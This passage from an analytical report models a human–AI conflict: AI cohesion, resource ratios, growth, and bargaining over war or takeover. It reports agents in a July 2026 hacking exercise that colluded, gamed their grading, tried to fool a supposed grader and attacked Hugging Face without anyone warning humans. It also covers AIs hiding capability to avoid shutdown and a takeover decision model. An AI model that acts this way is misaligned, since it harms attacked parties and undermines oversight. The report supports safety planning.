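Being alike can even be a handicap when a plan needs copies to do different things. If every driver picks the quiet road because it should be faster, it fills up. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested this with groups of nine agents that had to spread their requests over services with limited capacity. In two of the models, groups whose members all received the same number did markedly worse than groups whose members received different numbers, although the overall share of requests to each service was nearly the same. An easy remedy is for each agent to choose at random, independently of the others. With the best possible odds, nine such agents would complete 7.4 requests on average out of an attainable 8, or 93% of what a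 single planner could achieve.

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found a similar herding effect among seven agents competing for a scarce resource. In Johnson's calculations, identical agents that learned from past results overloaded the resource most, because they all moved together. When only two of the seven could use the resource at once, letting a more varied population form factions cut the overload rate by about 12 percentage points. This is weak evidence about a modern hostile AI, because the agents ran on very small, old models that only predicted the next number in a sequence, they couldn't talk to each other, and Johnson programmed the rules by which they formed factions.

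### How many copies there could be

According to a 2022 estimate based on a report by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, whoever trains the first AI that can do a remote worker's job could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, because training a model takes far more computing power than running it. The estimate placed that AI's arrival around 2036.

That would be 5–10% of the world's working-age population. If each copy were worth one worker and every worker counted, the resource ratio R would be between 10 and 20. It could fall towards 1 as the copies earned money and rented more computers. But the copies would outnumber the active and reserve members of the US armed forces by more than 100 to one, so if only those people could take part in the fight, R would be below 0.01. R therefore depends on which humans count, as well as on the number of copies.

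There seems to be no public estimate of how many agents the world's computers could run today, only counts from single projects. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's report that it ran about 10,000 agents at once on a famous mathematical problem in September 2026. With roughly five billion people of working age, R would be 500,000. That is far too high for all AI, because it counts only one project at one company and treats an agent that can do research mathematics as one average worker. The 2022 figure is still more useful for thinking about what could happen, though it is not a count of existing agents.

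### The July 2026 break-in

The largest known case of AI agents working together without permission began in a test. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. The exercises' designers estimate that 30–40% of them are impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but those with impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat, discovered they could leave each other messages, and eventually attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

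Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model.

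The agents organised themselves quickly. Within three hours of the first message, 53 of them had posted 1,188 messages. About ten hours after the start, a new agent arrived, took over the founder's notes and began handing out work. While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. During the attack on Hugging Face, other coordinators emerged and agents specialised in different parts of the job.

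The agents also invented rules for sharing resources, such as naming an owner, asking others to hold off, and giving them a chance to veto a plan. These rules did not always work. One agent allowed others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and then went ahead. Another found that its work had been overwritten despite a request to hold off. After a case of mistaken identity, at least 19 agents adopted digital signatures to prove who they were, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

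Moral disagreement was rare. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher, and the agent that proposed it obeyed. Many others noted that they were acting outside their task but carried on.

Most of the agents were trying to get a passing grade. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could have more than one. By the model's labels, 97 wanted information about the grading system or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, 25 had an assignment or a role in a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help other agents. The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail.

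Some agents risked failing their own exercise to gather information for the others. This seems to be only limited evidence that copies will sacrifice themselves for the group, because some had little to lose. Recruiters looked for agents that had almost used up their computing budget, and some volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances. One agent with a large budget left hesitated until others persuaded it to go ahead. Another, which had invented one of these experiments, cancelled its attempt because the risk to its grade was too high. The investigators noticed no free-riding, although this last case comes close.

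The agents also shared a mistaken belief that a grader would read their transcripts to see how they had found each answer, and hundreds of them spent days trying to fool it. OpenAI used no such grader. A single party with the same belief would have made the same error, so this waste isn't a coordination loss. But it suggests that a group of near-identical agents may have no member likely to question a false assumption.

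### What a participation rate of 58% would mean

Seven hundred out of 1,200 is 58%. If this were the AI's cohesion, humans with ten times its resources would need a cohesion of about 0.52 for a 90% chance of winning at a decisiveness d of 1, instead of the 0.90 they would need against a fully cohesive AI. But the rate depends on which agents we count. Some had stopped running before the attack started, and of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase, over 90% joined. Most agents in the test, though, never found the board. If there were 20,000 agents in total, only 3.5% took part.

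The table shows the human cohesion needed at R = 10 for each way of counting:

| Agents counted | AI cohesion | 50% chance | 90%, d = 1 | 99%, d = 1 | 90%, d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (perfectly united AI) | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | out of reach | 0.21 |
| Active on the board during the attack | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.81 | out of reach | 0.19 |
| All users of the board | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.52 | out of reach | 0.12 |
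| All agents in the test, if 20,000 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.007 |

At d = 1, even a united humanity would have a 99% chance only if the AI lost about nine tenths of its strength. The loss in the last row is that large, but only because most of the agents didn't know there was anything to join. An AI that planned a conflict would presumably make sure its copies could find each other first.

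None of these rates measures hostility to humans. The agents attacked a company because they hoped to learn something useful for their exercises, and the investigators found very little reasoning about how to avoid detection by people. An agent that will break rules alongside its peers for a better grade may not help them overthrow a government. The rates also count an agent that joined briefly the same as one that worked on the attack for a day, whereas cohesion depends on how much force the agents deliver.

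The agents also faced little pressure. No one offered them a separate deal or tried to turn them against each other, and Hugging Face shut them out only on 13 July. The nearest thing to a test came early on 12 July, when many agents stopped running at once, probably because something outside their control ended them. All eleven of the attack's most important coordinators were gone by then, and activity on the board fell sharply. But the attack had also produced little of use to the agents by that point, so we can't tell how much losing the coordinators mattered.

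The incident is more informative about whether AI systems would warn humans about each other. In the roughly 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none did. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* likewise finds no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others. These agents weren't assigned to guard anything, and some saw no obvious way to reach a human. Still, it would be unwise to count on AI systems to report each other without first testing whether they will.

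### Agents that serve different people

Agents do much worse when they have different goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving a whole group of users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. In one setting, four to sixteen researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In others, programmers competed for a place in a software release, or patients needed urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic.

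This design comes close to the definition of cohesion, because the single agent shows what the same model can achieve when it acts as one party. Dividing the team's score by the single agent's score gives a rough figure:

| Task and model | One agent for everyone | Separate agents that can talk | Implied cohesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 0.47 |
| Computing budget, Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 0.38 |
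| Software release, Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% | 0.88 |
| Software release, Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% | 0.84 |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls, Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 70% | 0.83 |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls, GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% | 57% | 0.61 |

The first four rows show the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible result. The clinic rows show the share of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while also rebooking anyone who lost an appointment.

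Most agents in the larger teams never acted. In teams of four that shared a computing budget, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents acted at least once. In teams of sixteen, only 10% and 25% did. That is an average of about three active agents in a team of four, and between two and four in a team of sixteen. The comparison is rough because the scenarios differed between team sizes, but the pattern resembles the free-riding equilibrium with linear costs, in which a larger alliance makes no more effort than a small one.

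GPT and Qwen agents also interfered with other agents, cancelling or shrinking their jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, whereas Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, presumably because at least one agent was setting priorities.

Adding a leader helped more. Paliskara and colleagues gave the Claude teams an extra agent that had no jobs of its own and directed the others, and scores rose at every team size. When the leader was also told to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight users outperformed the single agent, so their implied cohesion was above 1. A hostile AI could appoint a leader just as easily, and the agents in the July incident found leaders without anyone telling them to.

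Cutting off communication was a very effective way to divide AI agents in the computing-budget task. Teams that couldn't talk achieved only 7% of the best possible result with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5, which implies a cohesion of about 0.11 and 0.06, respectively. But in the clinic, where agents could still read shared patient notes, Opus 5 agents succeeded 81% of the time without direct messages and 70% with them. Blocking one channel may therefore do little to divide a hostile AI if its agents can coordinate through the things they are working on, as the agents in the July incident did when they used a shared software store as a message board.

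### Acting together without acting safely

A team of agents can work together well and still do harm that a lone agent would have avoided. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers on the same tasks. In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

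Teams gave up much more of their programs' ability to catch sepsis than single agents did, at least with the stronger models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams' programs than for single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 but only one point with Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each team member leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it. In a statistical model across all the Claude models, these behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference. The evidence was weaker in a second task, where agents built a news recommender and had to trade popularity against misinformation. Mythos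 Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at three points, so more capable models aren't consistently better or worse.

These teams worked together: they divided the work, combined the parts and delivered programs that were cheaper to use but missed more patients. The 59-point gap doesn't imply a 59% coordination loss for a hostile AI, because such an AI wouldn't be trying to protect patients.

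Diffusion of responsibility could still hurt such an AI in tasks where every copy must be careful, such as staying hidden. If each copy assumed that another was checking for leaks, humans might discover the plot sooner. Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably close the gap, but a simple remedy did in the sepsis task: a written safety specification combined with one agent that had the authority to fix any problem. A hostile AI could likewise put one copy in charge of secrecy.

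*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would form a faction inside a cooperative team. The researchers gave two agents a private channel without asking them to do anything improper. Most of the nineteen models showed some tendency to favour the pair over the team. This is weak evidence of bad intentions, because two agents that merely coordinate better with each other may also appear to collude. In the example the researchers give, one agent claims a job and asks its partner not to duplicate it.

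Agents also often wrote messages planning to collude and then chose actions that didn't carry out the plan. Nakamura and colleagues call this "collusion on paper". Judging the unity of AI agents only by their messages would therefore overestimate it. In the July incident, however, the agents did act on their plans.

### When a whole lineage changes sides

Unity among copies also affects how many of them would be hostile. In their evolutionary model, Lo and Zhao call an AI copy aligned if it spends some of its resources helping humans, and self-directed if it spends them all on copying itself. All copies in a *lineage* share the same weights and infrastructure, so one failure can affect them all at once. Humans can then restore the copies that have helped them. When copies act independently, natural selection can favour a lineage with both types. If a failure occurs in 5% of generations, helping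 reduces a copy's growth by 10%, and the AI can't repair itself, a lineage grows fastest when half its copies are aligned.

If all copies must do the same thing in each generation, the mixture stops being useful. Let f be the probability that the lineage chooses to help. Its long-run growth rate is then

I(f) = f × I_aligned + (1 − f) × I_self

where the two terms on the right are the growth rates from always helping and never helping. This is a straight line in f, so the best value is 0 or 1 unless the two growth rates are equal. Alignment becomes all-or-nothing.

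Coordination also makes alignment easier to lose as an AI learns to repair itself. With the same 5% and 10%, and humans who always restore the right copies, independent copies remain partly aligned until the AI's own repair capacity reaches about 53% of humans' capacity. A coordinated lineage switches from fully aligned to fully self-directed when the AI's capacity reaches about 16% of humans'.

This is a result about natural selection and doesn't show that copies would decide to rebel together. But it suggests why unity could be dangerous even if it doesn't make AI systems more hostile on average. Suppose humans have ten times the AI's resources and half its copies side with them. The humans' advantage then rises from 10:1 to 21:1 (10.5 against 0.5). If the copies always act as one, humans face either no conflict or the whole AI. Evidence that most copies behave well is also less reassuring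 if a single change in circumstances could alter the behaviour of all of them.

### Whether to assume perfect unity

A cohesion of 1 is too high for most of today's agents, especially when they serve different users or have no leader. It is more accurate for copies that have similar goals and can communicate freely. Over 90% of the agents active in the July incident joined the attack, though they still wasted effort on conflicts and duplicate work.

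More capable systems will probably be more united. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that developers will stop relying on prompts to organise teams of agents and instead train them to work together. OpenAI may have started already. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from each other so readily. Companies have a strong commercial reason to remove coordination losses among their agents through training, which governments can't do with each other. Agents could use the resulting skills for hostile purposes as well as useful ones.

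Planners should therefore keep assuming a cohesion of 1 for copies of a single model, because underestimating the AI's cohesion is worse than overestimating it. At R = 10 and d = 1, planners who expected the AI to deliver half its strength would accept a human cohesion of 0.45 as enough for a 90% chance of winning. If the AI turned out to be fully united, that chance would be 82%, and the risk of losing would nearly double.

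The assumption is much harder to defend for an alliance of AI systems from rival developers. The agents in the July incident were copies of two models from one company, and Srinivasan and colleagues used a single Claude model in each team. Systems from different companies would have different weights and might have different goals, so, like human governments, they could have trouble agreeing on a plan and dividing what they won.

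## The same inputs in every model, and how far the answers can be trusted

If humans have ten times the AI's resources (a resource ratio R of 10), in one model they can lose 90% of their strength and still have an even chance of winning. In another, 200 countries have an even chance only if each fails no more than 0.35% of the time. The models describe different ways coordination can fail, and a real coalition could fail in several at once.

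The table puts R = 10 through all of them. The last column sets decisiveness d to 1 in the models that use it.

| Case | What can go wrong | Limit for an even chance | Limit for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple contest | Share of strength lost | 90% | 10% |
| Free-riding, linear costs, equal stakes | Number of blocs | any number | out of reach |
| Weakest link, 200 members | Each member's chance of failing | 0.35% | 0.05% |
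| Park–Tegmark battles | Number of separate parts | 20 | 10 |
| Lanchester's square law, equal quality | Number of separate parts | 100 | 100 |
| Defection | Share of strength that changes sides | 45% | 1% |

The defection limits are stricter than those of the simple contest because defectors also strengthen the AI. R doesn't matter in the weakest-link case, because a single gap lets the AI survive, or in the free-riding case, because the even odds come from assuming that each bloc's stake equals the AI's. The difference between 20 parts and 100 comes mostly from the AI's recovery between battles, which Lanchester's law leaves out. Lanchester's law also leaves out luck, so its row has the same limit in both columns.

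The table has no row for battle records because they are used to estimate d, which makes no difference at even odds. All six rows assume that the AI acts as one party. If it could use only half its strength, R would effectively be 20. Humans could then tolerate losing 95% of their strength in the contest, or fighting in about 40 parts in Park and Tegmark's model and 400 under the square law. The weakest-link limit would stay at 0.35%.

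### Growth and delay

Every row treats R as fixed, but an AI could gain resources while humans argued about what to do. If the AI's resources double every T months and humans' stand still, the two sides' forces become equal after

T × log₂(cR)

months, where c is human cohesion. Halving cohesion always costs exactly one doubling time, whether humans start ten times or a thousand times ahead.

Nobody has measured how fast a hostile AI would grow, but some growth rates for the AI industry are available. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, and the computing power used to train leading language models doubles every 5.2 months. Epoch AI also finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If an AI's resources grew at these rates from R = 10, it would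 catch up after the following times:

| Growth rate | Doubling time | Full cohesion | Half cohesion | Quarter cohesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold each quarter | 9 months | 30 months | 21 months | 12 months |
| Largest data centre | 7 months | 23 months | 16 months | 9 months |
| Training of leading models | 5.2 months | 17 months | 12 months | 7 months |

At a cohesion of 0.10, the sides are already even at the start.

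These are the times until the two sides are evenly matched, and humanity would lose a good chance of winning much sooner. With a nine-month doubling time and d = 1, a fully united humanity's chance of winning would fall below 90% in about six weeks. With d = 3, this would take about 20 months.

The formula also measures the harm done by delay. If a coalition of all countries takes nine months longer to build than one with half the world's strength, the larger coalition will face an AI twice as strong, so its advantage will be no greater. A year's delay does as much harm as a 60% coordination loss. This is an argument for standing agreements that let some countries act before the rest have decided.

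Industry growth rates are a rough substitute for the growth rate of a hostile AI. The nine-month figure measures new sales, and the total stock of chips grows at the same rate only if sales have grown steadily for some time. Humans also own those chips, so their resources are growing too. If human resources doubled every 18 months and the AI's every nine, the ratio of human to AI resources would halve every 18 months, and a united humanity would have 60 months before the sides were even. But an AI that stole computing power could grow much faster than the industry does.

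It might not grow steadily either. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a population of agents that work together to break into computers and run more agents on them. In each period the agents make one joint attempt. If it succeeds, their number grows by a fraction κ. Whether or not it succeeds, they lose a fraction μ, for example because defenders shut them down. The population is expected to grow only if the attempt's chance of success is above μ/κ. If agents make their attempts separately, this condition doesn't depend on how many there are. If they collaborate, a larger group is more likely to succeed, so the population tends to shrink below a critical size and grow above it.

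For example, suppose success adds half as many agents again and a tenth disappear in each period. The attempt then needs a 20% chance of success to offset the losses. Suppose also that ten agents have a 5% chance and that each doubling of the group cuts its chance of failure by about 7%. The critical size is then about 56 agents. If defenders removed a fifth of the agents in each period instead of a tenth, it would rise to about 990. For a population between those sizes, doubling the removal rate would turn explosive growth into decline. Outside that range, it wouldn't change whether the population grows or shrinks. The same coordination loss could therefore make no difference to humans or lead to their defeat, depending on the size of the AI population.

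Delay also combines with the failures in the first table. Suppose a tenth of human strength defects at R = 10, the remaining humans deliver half of what they have, and they respond nine months late, after the AI's strength has doubled. Any one of these failures alone would leave humans with an 82% or 83% chance of winning at d = 1, but all three together leave them with 53%. The limits in the table are for one failure at a time, so a coalition can be well within every limit and still be at serious risk of losing.

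### Not knowing R

The calculations so far assume a known value of R. Suppose instead that the best estimate of R is 10, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten on a log scale. There is then about a two-in-three chance that the true value lies between 1 and 100. A fully united humanity has an 84% chance of being the stronger side, which falls to 76% with half cohesion and 50% with one-tenth cohesion.

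Halving cohesion lowers the probability that humans have the larger force by only eight percentage points, because most of the danger comes from the possibility that R is far below 10. If R were known to be 10, humans at half cohesion would certainly be stronger, with five times the AI's force. For humans to be 90% sure of having the larger force under this much uncertainty, the best estimate of R would have to be about 19 if they were united and about 38 if they were half united.

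The stronger side can still lose, so humanity's chance of winning is lower than its chance of being stronger. At d = 1, a united humanity wins 91% of the time if R is exactly 10, but 79% if R is this uncertain. A better estimate of R wouldn't by itself change who has more force, so it would help only if humans acted on it, for example by acting earlier if R turned out to be low.

A factor of ten is probably too small an allowance for error. The figures for AI agents earlier in this report imply an R anywhere from below 0.01 to 500,000, depending on which humans and which copies one counts. Most of that range comes from disagreement about what to count, which more data wouldn't settle.

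### Why humans and an AI might fight or make a deal

The chance of winning matters even if nobody fights, because it affects what each side can demand. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard bargaining model of war to AI systems of roughly human-level power. War destroys some of what the sides are fighting over, so there is normally a deal that both prefer to war. Each side will accept any deal worth at least its chance of winning times the value of what would be left after the war.

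If a war would destroy a fifth of the resources at stake and each side had an even chance of winning, each would expect 40% of the original total from fighting. Both would therefore prefer any deal that gives humans between 40% and 60%. A united humanity, with a 91% chance of winning at R = 10 and d = 1, could hold out for at least 73%. Humans who coordinate poorly can therefore lose a large share of the world's resources without a war.

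Disagreement about human cohesion could also cause the war. Suppose humans expect to act as one and insist on at least 73%, while the AI expects them to deliver only a tenth of their strength and insists on at least 40%. Those demands add up to 113%, so no deal can satisfy both sides.

Goldstein doesn't discuss cohesion in these terms but gives several reasons to expect the two sides to disagree about their chances. Test scores don't translate into odds of victory, the weapons would be new, and AI systems might make decisions far faster than people. The two sides would also have no earlier war between humans and AI systems to learn from. Humans may also be overconfident, because many doubt that an AI could ever be a real opponent.

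Even if the sides agreed on the odds today, the AI's growth would make a deal hard to keep. With a nine-month doubling time, a united humanity's chance of winning would fall from 91% to 50% in two and a half years. The AI could then demand better terms, so humans have a reason to attack while they are ahead, and the AI has a reason to strike before they do. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, observes that most formal work on war had focused more on poor information than on problems of this kind. Goldstein points out that some concessions make the problem worse. Accepting an off switch would weaken the AI, so it couldn't count on humans to keep their side of the bargain afterwards.

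Goldstein also thinks a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities because each has cities to lose. An AI may have no civilians, cities or territory, and its data centres may be inside human cities. If Goldstein is right, a conflict is more likely to end with one side taking everything, so the contest formula is better read as each side's chance of winning than as its share of the prize.

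The bargaining model doesn't show how good the odds must be to deter an AI. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) compares what an AI gains by cooperating, at the risk that humans shut it down, with what it gains by seizing control. In the main example, the AI discounts the future by 1% per period and has a 1% chance of being shut down in each one. Cooperation is then worth about 50 periods of reward and a successful takeover about 99, minus whatever the AI loses in the takeover.

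Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If it can fail, failure is worth nothing to the AI, and trying has no other downside, the AI would attack whenever its chance of success was above 51%. That threshold would be 92% if the chance of shutdown per period were 0.1%, and 9% if it were 10%, because the AI would then have little to lose. A human coalition with a 90% chance of winning would therefore deter the AI in the first two cases but not in the third.

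### Leverage that shrinks as the AI produces more

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, November 2026) gives a less hopeful view of peace. It models bargaining between humans and an AI that doesn't care about them, to find when humans can remain at least as well off as they were before AI. An agreement guarantees humans only what they would get if bargaining failed. That may be less than they had before AI, so even a peaceful agreement could leave them much worse off.

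Humans have two kinds of leverage in the model. The AI may need things they supply, such as labour and chips, and they may be able to hurt it if bargaining fails. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without humans, γ the fraction of that output it would lose in a conflict, and x the share of all resources that humans need to be as well off as before. Humans can reach that level only if

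x < (1 − θ) + γ

In Mohseni's formula for human welfare, x is the share of all resources that humans need. It equals 1 divided by the factor by which AI raises the productivity of resources in human hands, so if that factor is ten, humans need a tenth of all resources. Suppose the AI could produce 95% of its output without humans and would lose 6% of its output in a conflict (γ = 0.06). Human leverage is then 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11, just above the 0.10 they need. If the AI's output doubles and humans can still destroy only the same amount, γ falls to 0.03 and leverage to 0.08, which is too little.

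A 50% coordination loss would have the same effect if it halved the damage humans could do. In this respect the model matches the growth formula, in which halving cohesion harms humans as much as letting the AI double. The leverage humans have because the AI needs them is different, since it shrinks as the AI becomes independent, however well humans fight.

Mohseni assumes, but does not derive, that the damage humans can do fails to keep up with the AI's output. Whether that's true probably depends on how humans do the damage. If they can destroy a fixed number of machines, γ shrinks as the AI builds more. If they can cut the power to a tenth of its data centres, the AI loses about a tenth of its output however productive those centres have become. This is a reason to care about control of electricity and chip supplies as well as the number of weapons.

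Control of supplies gives humans leverage only if the suppliers act together. In Mohseni's model, if the AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical human groups, the groups undercut each other until each gets only what it would have got without a deal. Two competing suppliers can therefore lose all the leverage that a single supplier would have.

In the model, humans could also dangerously overestimate R because capable AIs may hide their ability. If humans would halt an AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI gains by appearing weak, provided that the loss from hiding is smaller than the value of continuing times the chance of not getting caught. Mohseni shows that under certain conditions all highly capable AIs would hide their ability, including aligned ones that want to continue their work. Humans would then overestimate R when it was low, which is when they most need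 an accurate estimate.

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more optimistic about what happens after humans lose their military advantage. A selfish AI that expects to last a long time would take only part of what people produce, because taking everything would leave less to take later. Competition between AIs would restrain them further if people could move from one to another. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI cares little about the future.

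Thompson and Mohseni disagree mainly about whether a very capable AI would still want what humans produce. Thompson's AI does, so it has a reason to keep people productive. Once Mohseni's AI can do everything itself, anything it leaves to humans is a loss to it. Thompson's argument is therefore most useful for the period before full automation, and even then, most people would not consider it safe to live under an AI that taxes everyone.

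### Different kinds of strength

Dividing human resources by the AI's assumes that the two are comparable. Soldier numbers in two similar armies may be comparable, but an AI could be much faster than humans while having far fewer factories. Goldstein notes that biological and chemical weapons may not harm an AI, so an arsenal that matters a lot between states could add nothing to R.

Suppose humans have 1,000 times the AI's manufacturing capacity and ten times its computing power, but respond to events only a tenth as fast. At d = 1, a united humanity has a 99.9% chance of winning if production decides the conflict, but a 9% chance if reaction speed does. Taking the geometric mean of the three ratios gives R = 10 and a 91% chance of winning, which matches neither case.

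Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that neither AI capability nor human control over AI has an agreed single scale. They say an AI's effective power depends on its cognitive abilities, autonomy, resources, delegated authority, coordination and surroundings, but they deliberately don't give a formula for combining these. They also include a symbol for society's capacity to coordinate but warn that it is "not a calibrated index". Cohesion, c, is also uncalibrated outside a model, because nobody can observe what humans would deliver if they acted as one party.

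Research on states gives some support to this criticism, though Carroll and Kenkel's score for predicting military disputes shows that better measures are possible. Beckley (2018), in *The power of nations*, finds that resources predict the outcomes of wars and disputes between great powers more accurately once you subtract what countries spend on policing, protecting and serving their people. *Deficiency of Disparity* says that broad national totals predict poorly partly because they leave out doctrine, readiness and the ability to send forces where they are needed.

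Beckley's correction could be large for humans. If they have 100 times the AI's resources but need 90% of them to keep people fed, housed and safe, they have only ten times the AI's resources left to fight with. The AI also has to power and repair its computers, but it has no population to look after. Someone estimating R should probably subtract these needs first and then give separate ratios for production, computing power and speed, even though that means giving up a single answer.

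### Whether such models are worth building

One reason to build explicit models is that people otherwise usually rely on hidden ones. Gleditsch (2022), in *One without the Other?*, argues that policy advice is a prediction, since it includes claims about what different actions would lead to. A government that spends its money on a treaty instead of on computer security has guessed which failure is more dangerous, whether or not anyone has written the guess down.

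Writing a model down at least lets people see what they disagree about. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a logistic contest function to argue that self-interest could lead countries to stop racing towards superintelligence. A single uncertainty parameter determines how much a small lead helps, and as the parameter approaches zero, even the smallest lead guarantees victory. Someone who rejects the argument can say which value they would use instead. Crawley and Tanaka likewise offer their theory to make assumptions explicit and don't expect precise predictions from it.

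Some models also make claims that evidence can refute. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (Graber, 2026) tested one against records of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. A mean field game models many small players who each respond to the crowd as a whole. In Graber's version, agents attack only if they are confident enough that a grader will check how they found their answers. The required confidence is the danger they see in attacking, divided by the sum of that danger and their ability to alter the record. If the danger is 1 and the ability is 9, agents need to be more than 10% confident. Tripling the danger raises this to 25%.

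The first version of the model didn't fit the records, and Graber used each failure to revise it. Most of the agents on the message board joined within a day. Graber found that public discoveries explained this rush better than a bank-run effect, where each agent joins because others have. Each discovery made attacking worthwhile at a lower level of confidence. The model still couldn't explain when the discoveries happened, because about a dozen coordinating agents made them.

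The participation rate of over 90% may partly reflect similar AI agents reacting alike to the same news, which is weaker evidence that they would stay cohesive under pressure. Graber reports the failures as part of the case for the method, arguing that a method's models must be able to fail.

Most of the models in the table do poorly by that standard. According to the Dupuy Institute, Stephen Biddle thinks nobody has found empirical support for Lanchester's theory. Nobody can test the 0.35% limit by experiment, because that would require 200 countries to try to contain an AI. Saklakov calls a 5% threshold for a significant incentive to attack "somewhat arbitrary", but a reader who sees only the number won't know that.

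Sienicki and Sienicki avoid this danger by leaving out the numbers, but then we can say only that delay and division are both bad, not that nine months of delay might be as bad as a 50% loss from division. It seems better to keep the numbers and use them only to compare options, especially where very different models agree on the comparison.

### Comparisons that hold in every model

Few comparisons pass that test. More human resources help in the simple contest and in both battle models, but make no difference when free-riding blocs already leave resources unspent or when a containment effort has one gap. Uniting humanity usually helps, but in Park and Tegmark's model at R = 10, humanity does better in four or five parts than in one.

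Dividing the AI doesn't improve humans' chances in every model. Goldstein suggests building AI systems with different architectures so that it is harder for them to combine, and cites Thomas Schelling's example of a man with six bullets who holds off a mob of twenty because the mob can't coordinate. But in Park and Tegmark's model, if humans are divided into 50 parts, splitting the AI in two lowers humans' chance of winning from 20% to 16%, because the AI can then survive an extra defeat. This drop is almost certainly an artefact of the model.

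Two comparisons do hold in all six rows of the table, if ties count:

- Preventing a bloc from defecting to the AI is worth at least as much as persuading a bystander of the same size to fight. The two are worth the same under the weakest-link rule, where a negligent country and a hostile one both leave the AI somewhere to run. Elsewhere a defector usually does more harm, provided that its strength adds to the AI's.
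- Acting earlier is at least as good as acting later with the same forces, as long as the AI is growing faster than humans are. A weakest-link effort gains nothing from speed if the number of places to check stays the same, but it never loses by it.

Acting early improves humans' chance of winning a fight, but not necessarily their chance of avoiding one. In Saklakov's model, an AI that expects humans to shut it down soon will attack at much worse odds than one that doesn't expect this. A policy of rapid shutdowns could therefore improve humans' chances in a war while making war more likely.
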